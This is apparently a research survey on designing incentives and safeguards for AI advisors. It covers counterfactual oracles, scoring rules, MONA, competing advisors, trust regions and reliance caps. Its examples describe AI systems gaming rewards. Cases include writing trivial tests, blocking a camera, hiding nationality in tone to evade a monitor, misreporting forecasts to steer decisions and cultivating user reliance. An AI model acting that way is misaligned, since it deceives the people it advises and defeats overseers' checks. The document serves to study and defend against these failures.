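Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, cut the dependence physically. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI system that can only answer questions. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides its answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. The rest of the time, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

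*R* = *I* · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation. The negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², is an example. Persuading a reader can't raise this reward, because there is never a reader when the reward is above or below zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the actual world no longer affects the oracle's reward.

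Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, because the company then earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6, the counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, and after publication the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for published forecasts could score perfectly by forecasting 10.5, since the company would then earn 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero for the forecasts that nobody read, but not for the published ones.

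This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because somebody acted on them. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle plans with, so no real answer is lost.

In the original design, the oracle learns only from erasures. At an erasure rate of 1%, 10,000 questions produce 100 training examples, and in a clinic each example would be a patient whose doctor went without the advice. The clinic also couldn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

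The larger problem is that, for many decisions, this design makes the oracle answer the wrong question. A doctor who asks whether a treatment will work wants to know what will happen if they use it. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the oracle can learn this only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure.

### Why an accurate forecaster can still mislead

The doctor could instead ask for a forecast for each treatment, choose the most promising one and score the forecaster on the result. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.1. The quadratic score, a standard proper scoring rule, pays

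2*p* − (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²),

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An honest forecast earns 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 on average if the decider takes A, and 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 if the decider takes B. B pays more because its result is easier to predict. A forecaster who claims that A has only a 5% chance gets B chosen and earns the 0.82.

Nobody tries A, so no result ever shows that the 5% forecast is false. B succeeds 10% of the time, as forecast, so forecasts for the actions taken stay perfectly calibrated. The decider's success rate has fallen from 50% to 10%, but checking the advisor's record would not reveal the problem.

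Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this obstacle is general, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains. If the decider always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can ensure that the advisor does best by being honest. A symmetric rule stays the same if "success" and "failure" swap labels.

Othman and Sandholm also found an asymmetric rule that works for this decider. It pays 2*p* − *p*² after a success and −*p*² after a failure, where *p* is now the forecast chance of success. An honest forecast earns *p*² on average, which is 0.25 for A and 0.01 for B, so the forecaster gains when the decider takes the better action. But the forecaster still has no reason to be accurate about B as long as B looks worse than A.

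Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, describe every score that makes honesty optimal, for any way of choosing an action. Their theorem implies that a forecaster has a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if each action has some chance of being taken, because its expected score can't depend on what it says about an action the decider will never try. In one of their schemes, the decider picks each action with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. Here the decider would pick A five times out of six, and so succeed 43% of the time instead of 50%.

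The decider can experiment less often if it gives more weight to scores on rarely chosen actions. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that dividing each score by the probability of the action taken makes the expected score independent of those probabilities. If the decider takes the better-looking action 99% of the time, it multiplies any score on the other action by 100. The forecaster then expects 0.50 + 0.82 = 1.32 whichever action it makes look better, and a false forecast only reduces the total.

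Hudson doubts that people could use this in practice. A person often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probability of choosing it. The smaller that probability is, the more data training requires. A doctor would also find it hard to justify giving one patient in a hundred an inferior treatment to give the software an incentive to report honestly.

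Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), as summarised by Hudson, avoid randomisation. They have the expert name the best action and pay it in proportion to the benefit that follows, so recommending A earns five times as much as recommending B. However, someone has to put a value on every outcome, and the scheme can fail if an outcome changes the decider's values or their ability to report honestly. The scheme resembles a team objective with a decider who always follows the advice. If the decider can refuse, an expert with this reward again gains by being persuasive.

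### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson's solution keeps the symmetric score and has two or more advisors forecast the same actions. Each advisor's reward is its own score minus the average of the others' scores. If there are two honest advisors and the decider takes B instead of A, both scores rise from 0.50 to 0.82, so each advisor's reward stays at zero. The advisors can still influence the decision, but they no longer gain by shifting it to an action that is easier to forecast.

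The decider judges each action by its most favourable forecast. Suppose one advisor falsely claims that A has a 5% chance and the other honestly says 50%. The decider takes A, and the false forecast scores 0.095 on average while the honest one scores 0.50. The dishonest advisor therefore earns 0.095 − 0.50 = −0.405 and the honest one earns 0.405. If both said 5%, the decider would take B and each would earn 0, but either could then gain 0.405 by telling the truth. Exaggerating B's chances also fails, because the decider would take B and the exaggerated forecast would score worse on average than an honest one.

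The table compares these scores in the example. The numbers are comparable only within a row, since each scheme has its own scale.

| How the forecaster earns its score | Honest forecasts | A understated at 5% | Decider's success rate with honest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score, best-looking action | 0.50 | 0.82 | 50% |
| Asymmetric score, best-looking action | 0.25 | 0.01 | 50% |
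| Actions chosen in proportion to forecasts | 0.26 | 0.06 | 43% |
| 99% best-looking action, with rescaled scores | 1.32 | 0.92 | 49.6% |
| Quadratic score minus an honest rival's | 0 | −0.41 | 50% |

Hudson proves that with this kind of competition the decider takes the best action in every equilibrium, and that only zero-sum scoring can achieve this. In a toy environment, training on the zero-sum score improved forecasts and decisions. It also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned, and did this faster than taking away the incentive for it.

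The main proof assumes that every advisor knows the true probabilities. Two copies of one model could share a mistaken belief about A, and neither would correct the other. The decider also has to keep to the more favourable forecast when advisors disagree, which Hudson concedes may be hard. With two advisors, many deciders can use the average forecast instead.

### When the expert cares about the decision itself

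The forecasters discussed so far care only about their scores. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers one who also has a stake in the decision. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain is likely enough, in a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor books it. Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, which sets a payment so that the payment plus the expert's stake in the decision equals a proper score.

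Suppose the mayor books the hall when the forecast chance of rain is above 40%, the forecaster believes it is 30%, and the kickback is worth 0.10. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster expects to lose only 0.024 by saying 41% instead of 30%, so lying pays. It stops paying if the mayor deducts 0.10 whenever the hall is booked. But if the mayor thinks the kickback is 0.05 and deducts only that, lying still pays. A forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 10% would expect to lose 0.19 by saying 41%, which is more than the kickback, and so would be honest even with no deduction. Boutilier proves limits on how much an expert can gain by misreporting, and on how much this can harm the decider, when the decider knows the expert's stake only roughly.

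A developer who rewards an advisor for acceptance knows exactly how large the advisor's stake is, so compensating for that stake amounts to removing the reward. Compensation is more useful when the stake comes from another source, such as a commission, though a preference that a model picked up in training would be hard to measure.

### Keeping the advisor away from its own answer key

All these schemes also assume that whoever scores the advice learns what really happened. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, July 2026) considers paid advice whose evaluator might be a language model that reads the advice. Della Penna argues that an advisor's report should influence the decision but not the label that determines the advisor's payment. A company hiring someone to migrate its computer system could use every bidder's report to choose a plan, then pay the winner according to hidden tests, records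 of what ran and later audits. Using Penda's "left in red" rate as a reward would violate this rule, because the advisor's own verdicts determine the rate.

Some influence on the label usually remains. Let *ε* be the most that an adviser's report can change the probability of any result in its own evaluation, and *L* how strongly payment depends on that evaluation. Let *γ* be what honest advice earns over the best dishonest alternative if there is no such influence, and *D* the most the adviser could gain from the decision itself. Della Penna proves that honesty remains optimal if

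*γ* > *D* + 2*Lε*.

With *γ* = 0.2, *D* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, honesty is safe as long as *ε* is below 0.075. Doubling all payments doubles *γ* and *L* but not *D*, so the limit rises to 0.0875. The limit stays below 0.1 however large the payments are. A company can therefore offset an adviser's outside interest by paying more, but higher payments don't solve the problem of an evaluator that the adviser can sway.

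Basing the evaluation on independent evidence in a random share of cases reduces the influence in proportion to that share. Outside testing can't certify that *ε* is small when evaluations are complex, so Della Penna recommends building the limit into the evaluator. These measures don't create the reward for honesty, so Della Penna relies on scores such as Hudson's for that, and leaves collusion and poor evaluators as separate problems.

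### Rewarding one step at a time

Outcomes can be a poor basis for reward when the AI system takes many steps and early ones affect how later ones are judged. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the consequences, so the system looks ahead only as far as the overseer does.

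In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. MONA used the same ratings, but rewarded the first step only for the tests' validity and correctness, with no credit for the program passing them later. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

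In another test, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

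Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that a system trained with MONA no longer has an incentive to control the overseer's later approval, but still has one to control approval of its current step, for example by making a rater think that the step will turn out well. They say that MONA can't solve sycophancy. For an advisor, the method is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero in Oberman's model, which removes the incentive to cultivate reliance but not the incentive to overstate confidence in its current answer. An overseer who thought it useful for users to trust the advisor could also restore the incentive to cultivate reliance by approving of messages that build trust.

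The overseer's judgement now matters more, because it supplies all the foresight. Letting the overseer check real or simulated outcomes can undo the protection. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based approval in the loan test on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hints about nationality returned. But to reduce sycophancy, Liang and colleagues recommend showing raters the simulated results of advice before they rate it. Their approach looks better for an advisor that answers single questions, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved wrong answers that they couldn't check. An advisor that works with the same person for months could exploit ratings made with or without seeing outcomes, and nobody has shown how to combine the two safely.

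MONA also prevents a system from learning good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players before it proved brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and preferred to monitor those systems more closely.

Their clearest results also depended on an unusually good overseer. In a simple grid game, a system should push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that ordinary training led to this cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval produced no cheating and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The best version still produced no cheating, but the system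 behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the failures to too little training. A system that seldom completes the task has had little opportunity to learn to cheat at it, so this pilot is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

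## Protecting the decider: competing advisors, limits on influence and outside checks

A clinic that buys an AI advisor usually can't change the reward its developer trained it with, and may not know what that reward was. The clinic can still choose how far to act on the advice, what to tell the advisor, whom else to ask and what to pay its own staff for. Most of these measures leave the advisor's incentive in place but limit what the advisor can achieve by following it.

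### Discounting extreme reports

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) works out how a cautious decider should use an advisor that may be hostile. With a known probability, the advisor honestly reports its estimate. Otherwise it sends whatever message will hurt the decider most. The decider wants the rule with the best expected payoff in this worst case. Under every optimal rule, the decider takes reports inside a "trust region" at face value and treats any report outside it as if it lay on the region's edge. For a yes-or-no question, the region is an interval around the decider's starting estimate.

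Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient has a disease. An honest advisor's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. The doctor must state a probability, and the loss is the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 for disease, 0 for none). If the advisor has a 90% chance of being honest, the formula gives a trust region from 24% to 76%, so the doctor should treat a report of 95% as 76%.

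In 1,000 consultations, an honest advisor reports a chance of disease above 76% for about 215 patients, and 88% of them have the disease. A hostile advisor adds about 50 such reports for patients whose true chance averages only 25%, so 76% of the combined 265 patients have the disease.

| Average squared error | Honest advisor | Hostile advisor | 90% chance of an honest advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
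| Ignore all advice | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Believe every report | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.225 |
| Treat extreme reports as 24% or 76% | 0.176 | 0.449 | 0.203 |

Discounting extreme reports adds little error if the advisor is honest and prevents much of the damage if it is hostile. If the advisor has a 99% chance of being honest, the region widens to 8–92%. At 80% it narrows to 33–67%, and at 50% or below the doctor should ignore the advisor. When there are more than two possible states of the world, advice can be worth having even if the advisor is probably hostile.

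The stubborn juror in Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment became almost certain of guilt when the prosecutor invented evidence. A juror who discounted extreme claims would have given the prosecutor less to gain from fabricating a confession. A rule of discounting extreme claims also doesn't require the decider to resist the temptation to abandon it, as an overly strict standard does. Dworczak and Smolin prove that, with finitely many possible reports, some optimal rule is also the decider's best response to a hostile advisor's strategy.

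When the decider can only accept or reject the advice and has no information of their own, the best rule is much cruder, and is almost always to trust all of the advice or none of it. In the earlier example, where a referral is right for 30% of patients, a decider who always follows a fully informed advisor is correct with probability α, because a hostile advisor would be wrong every time. A decider who ignores the advice and never refers anyone is correct 70% of the time. The decider should therefore follow the advice only if α is above 70%.

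In practice, nobody knows α. The worst case is also too pessimistic for an advisor trained to get its advice accepted. Such an advisor gains nothing from harm itself, and may give sound advice whenever the decider would readily accept it. The rule's guarantee covers this advisor too, but the decider may give up useful information to get that guarantee.

### Telling the advisor less

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) limit what an AI knows about patients. In their example, a designer knows that 40% of a population needs a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it earns 1, treating one who doesn't loses 1, and treating nobody earns 0. The designer gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks the AI how the attribute relates to the need for treatment.

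Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. If the AI reports this, the designer treats that group and earns an average of 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI could instead claim that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. The designer would then treat the larger group, none of whom benefits, and lose an average of 0.6 per patient. Checking the AI's claims against established data would not expose the lie, because two thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the share of all patients the designer knows need treatment.

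The designer can limit the damage by revealing only attributes that single out small groups. Suppose 25% of a population needs treatment and an attribute picks out 1% of patients. To get the other 99% treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them need it, which contradicts the known 25%, so it can cause the mistreatment of at most 1% of patients. This protection depends on the need being rare. If half the population needs treatment, the AI can make a consistent case for treating the 99%.

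The limit also reduces the benefit, since an honest AI could now help at most 1 in 100 patients, although 25 of them need treatment. When the need is this rare, revealing more raises the best outcome and lowers the worst at a constant rate, so a designer who only weighs the best outcome against the worst should reveal either everything useful or nothing. But small groups suit a designer who needs a firm limit on harm.

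As a defence against influence, withholding facts about the decider from a medical advisor may harm its advice much less than withholding medical facts would. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out gullible users from what they revealed about themselves. A clinic's advisor needs the patient's symptoms, but it has no medical use for a record of which clinicians accept alerts without reading them.

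### Several advisors with different stakes

Consulting several advisors can help if their stakes differ. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor whose AI advisors each favour a particular company's drugs. Suppose three companies each make one drug and each have their own advisor. Every advisor values a prescription at *u*, the benefit to the patient, plus 0.3 if its own company makes the drug. Whichever drug the doctor prescribes, the average of the three values is *u* + 0.1. Since the bias adds the same amount to every drug's average, the averages rank the drugs as the doctor would.

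The general condition is that some mixture of the advisors' goals comes close to the user's:

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε for every action *a* and state of the world *y*.

*U*ᵢ is the value advisor *i* puts on the result and *u* is the value the user puts on it, both from 0 to 1. The weights *w*ᵢ are non-negative and add to 1, and *c* is any constant. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user then gets at least what a perfectly aligned advisor would provide, minus 2ε.

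The proof uses the fact that, in equilibrium, no advisor can gain by switching to the advice a perfectly aligned advisor would give. Whichever advisor switched, the user would learn the best action and take it. The weighted average of the advisors' gains would then be within 2ε of the user's gain. Since no advisor would gain, the user can't be missing out on more than 2ε.

The condition fails when the advisors share a bias. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. The average is still *u* + 0.1 for each drug but only *u* for no drug, so the smallest possible ε is 0.05 and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.1. Competition between drug companies can correct advice about which drug to choose, but it may not correct their shared preference for prescribing something. Similarly, if several chatbots all earn approval by flattering users, adding another trained on the same approval ratings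 won't help.

The theorem also assumes that users know how each advisor behaves and respond optimally, that the advisors don't collude, and that an aligned advisor could communicate the best action. Collina and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. In one version, users make random errors and the guarantee is weaker. In another, the user tests every advisor and then relies only on the one that leads to the best decisions, which gives near-optimal results as long as the mixture condition holds. But the test has to measure the decisions rather than users' impressions. In Sabour and colleagues' coping situations, users' impressions slightly favoured the manipulative chatbot.

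Collina and colleagues found some support for the mixture condition. In one test, a language model with a hand-written prompt stood in for the user, and up to 100 rephrased versions of the prompt served as advisors. The user and advisors all judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best mixture of advisors matched the "user" substantially better than any single advisor did, and the result was similar when real people's answers to opinion polls replaced the model's judgments. However, rephrasing a prompt probably produces scattered errors, which averaging removes, while companies that train on similar data and similar ratings may produce advisors with similar errors, which averaging would not remove.

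### An advisor that expects a second opinion

Competition protects a user who understands the advisors' strategies. A user who simply averages what they hear is in a weaker position, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* shows. In its model, a client may ask a personal AI for a second opinion, and the advisor can predict what that AI will say. The client's final figure is a weighted average of their own estimate *m*, with a weight of 1, the advisor's recommendation *S*, with a weight of *v*, and the personal AI's answer *P*, with a weight of *k* if they consult it. An advisor that wants the final figure to be *T* should recommend

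*S* = *T* + (*T* − *m*)/*v* + Δ(*T* − *P*), where Δ = (1 + 1/*v*) · *pt*/((1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*).

Here *p* is the probability that the client consults the personal AI, and *t* = *k*/(1 + *v*) is that AI's relative influence. The last term in *S* pushes the recommendation away from the second opinion to cancel it out.

Suppose the right figure is 80, and the client and the personal AI both estimate it correctly, but the advisor's target is 100. The final figure is the average of the opinions, weighted equally. If the client never asks for a second opinion, the advisor recommends 120, and the average of 80 and 120 is 100. If the client always asks the personal AI for one, the advisor recommends 140, and the average of 80, 140 and 80 is still 100, so the accurate second opinion doesn't change the result.

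Clients do better if the advisor can't tell whether they will ask for a second opinion. If the chance of asking is one half, the advisor's best recommendation is about 126, and the client ends up at 103 without the second opinion and 95 with it. A client can also gain by asking a source whose answer the advisor can't foresee, or by capping extreme figures. If a client who always asks treated anything above 110 as 110, the final figure would be 90.

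The advisor may also be trying to lead the client to the truth, in which case offsetting the error in a second opinion helps the client. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* tested this case with 69 people in a university course, who forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a city grant. The researchers wrote the recommendations and labelled them as coming from an "enterprise AI" or a "personal AI". When participants saw both, their final forecasts put a weight of about 0.35 on their own first estimate, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. In some rounds, the enterprise AI's error was equal and opposite to the personal AI's. Participants' average error in those rounds was 24.9, compared with 30.3 for ordinary advice, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher, so there may have been no gain.

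The experiment also suggests that many people won't make much effort to get a second opinion. In ten rounds, participants had to type a short code to see the personal AI's advice, and 20 of the 69 never saw it.

### One-time checks, caps and resets

An advisor that advises someone for months can also gain by building up that person's reliance on it. Oberman uses the model of cultivation described earlier to compare three safeguards: a check at launch, a permanent cap on reliance and a periodic reset.

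Suppose a regulator finds that new users barely follow an advisor, and approves it on condition that no single message shifts behaviour by more than the user's current reliance allows. Every message meets that condition, because a message can affect only the share of behaviour that follows advice. Meanwhile, reliance can grow, and in the earlier example the decider's guarantee falls by nearly half without any message failing the check. Oberman proves that no limit based only on reliance at launch can rule out an almost total loss. A regulator would learn more by measuring how fast messages build reliance and how long users stay, which determine whether cultivation benefits the advisor.

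A cap is an outside rule that keeps reliance at or below a fixed level. A clinic could approximate one by having staff decide a random share of cases without the advisor. In Oberman's smallest example, a cap of 20% guarantees the decider 80% of the value they could secure alone. The general bound is much weaker. If future rounds are discounted by γ and each round is worth at most 1, a cap of *C* limits the total loss to *C*/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.95, the most anyone could lose is 20, so the bound of 80 from a 20% cap gives no protection. A 2% cap gives a bound of 8.

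A cap also doesn't undo steering that has already happened. Suppose a decider starts in a good situation, and each round the advisor pushes them towards a bad one that they can never leave, such as having sold a family business. With reliance capped at 5%, they have a 95% chance of staying in the good situation each round. The cap slows the harm, but the chance that they are still there falls to 49% after 14 rounds and 8% after 50. Below the cap, the advisor may still have an incentive to encourage reliance.

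A reset returns reliance to zero after a fixed number of rounds, so an advisor has less time to benefit from having raised it. In the earlier example, a cultivating message loses 0.1 of approval now and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. In a 15-round session, 14 rounds follow the first message. At γ = 0.95 their combined weight is 9.73, so the gain is 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost. A 16th round raises the gain to 0.102, so the optimal advisor cultivates in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

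These figures are illustrative and are not a basis for setting a session length. If a cultivating message reduced approval by only 0.05, cultivation would increase the advisor's total reward in sessions of seven rounds. It is also unclear how a company would reset a user's reliance. It can delete the chatbot's memory, but reliance is the user's habit, and a user who returns the next morning may be just as trusting. If reliance survives the reset, an advisor that earns reward across sessions can still benefit from it.

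Both safeguards make a good advisor less useful. If an advisor is right in 80% of disagreements and the decider can't tell which, cutting the decider's acceptance rate from 50% to 20% lowers joint accuracy in those cases from 50% to 32%. If the advisor is right in only 40% of them, the same cut raises accuracy from 50% to 56%. Resets take away memory and continuity, which matter to a patient with a long history or a programmer on a large project. Oberman adds that neither safeguard restores skills lost through disuse, and that the people who enforce a cap may themselves rely on the advisor.

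### Paying people to decide for themselves

People also accept advice because checking it takes effort. In Bansal and colleagues' model, this effort can make it worthwhile for a person to accept advice that is less accurate than their own judgement. Doing so is sensible for that person but bad for a patient or employer who suffers the consequences of mistakes.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for solving a problem correctly alone. If the effort of working alone is equivalent to a loss of λ and the person succeeds with probability *a*, a bonus of λ/*a* offsets that effort on average, so the person no longer has a reason to accept advice that is less accurate than their own judgement.

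They tested the idea on 180 people in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images, each from one of 16 categories. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or identified the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had identified the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had identified the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

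| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Correct where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
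| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed what people did, but the fall in direct acceptance overstates how much more they thought for themselves. Some participants said they chose to solve images even when they agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus. The size of the fall also depends on the statistical weighting, which gives some participants far more influence than others. A simple average of the paper's figures across three types of image gives acceptance rates of 48%, 21% and 33%.

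The evidence for better decisions is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain in overall accuracy as highly significant, with a *t*-value of 5.04. But their standardised effect is only 0.09, which with 60 people in each group would ordinarily produce a *t*-value of about 0.5. By the same calculation, even the 7-point gain on images where people usually beat the AI could be due to chance. Participants with the selective bonus also found the task more demanding and finished fewer images.

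This AI was not trained to win acceptance, and an advisor that was could easily defeat the selective bonus. The bonus is available only when the AI displays low confidence, so an advisor that inflated its confidence would also cancel the payment for checking its advice. An employer using this scheme should therefore base the bonus on the advisor's measured accuracy in similar cases.

### Checking outside the conversation

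When consultants checked GPT-4's advice by asking it to justify its answer, they often got a more persuasive case for the same conclusion. A check is more useful if nothing the advisor says can affect the result, as when someone runs a program, examines a patient or reads a cited document itself.

The check also has to test the particular claim. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, comparing the AI's lie about the larger group with the known 40% rate can't expose it. But suppose a test can show whether a patient needs the treatment, and the designer tests five patients picked at random from that group and finds that none needs it. If two thirds of the group really did, the chance of this result would be (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%.

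Random selection matters because people tend to check advice that looks doubtful, and an advisor can avoid being checked by sounding certain. Random checks are better at exposing a pattern of mistakes than at protecting any one decision. A clinic that checks 10% of recommendations has a 90% chance of missing a particular mistake, but a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 mistakes. The checks must also be hard to anticipate, unlike the simple tests that faulty programs came to pass more often in Wen and colleagues' study.

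For single high-stakes decisions, Dworczak and Smolin suggest combining outside checks with the trust region. A radiologist, for example, would treat a near-certain AI report as strong evidence, but would need support from the patient's history, a further test or another person before acting as if it were certain. That person should form a view before seeing the AI's report, so that the report can't sway them.

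Some questions have no outside check, such as whether a partner's silence means contempt. A user who asks a chatbot about this can also consult a friend, but the friend may know only what the user has told them, perhaps in the chatbot's words. Sharma and colleagues found that relationships were among the subjects with the most potential for disempowerment.
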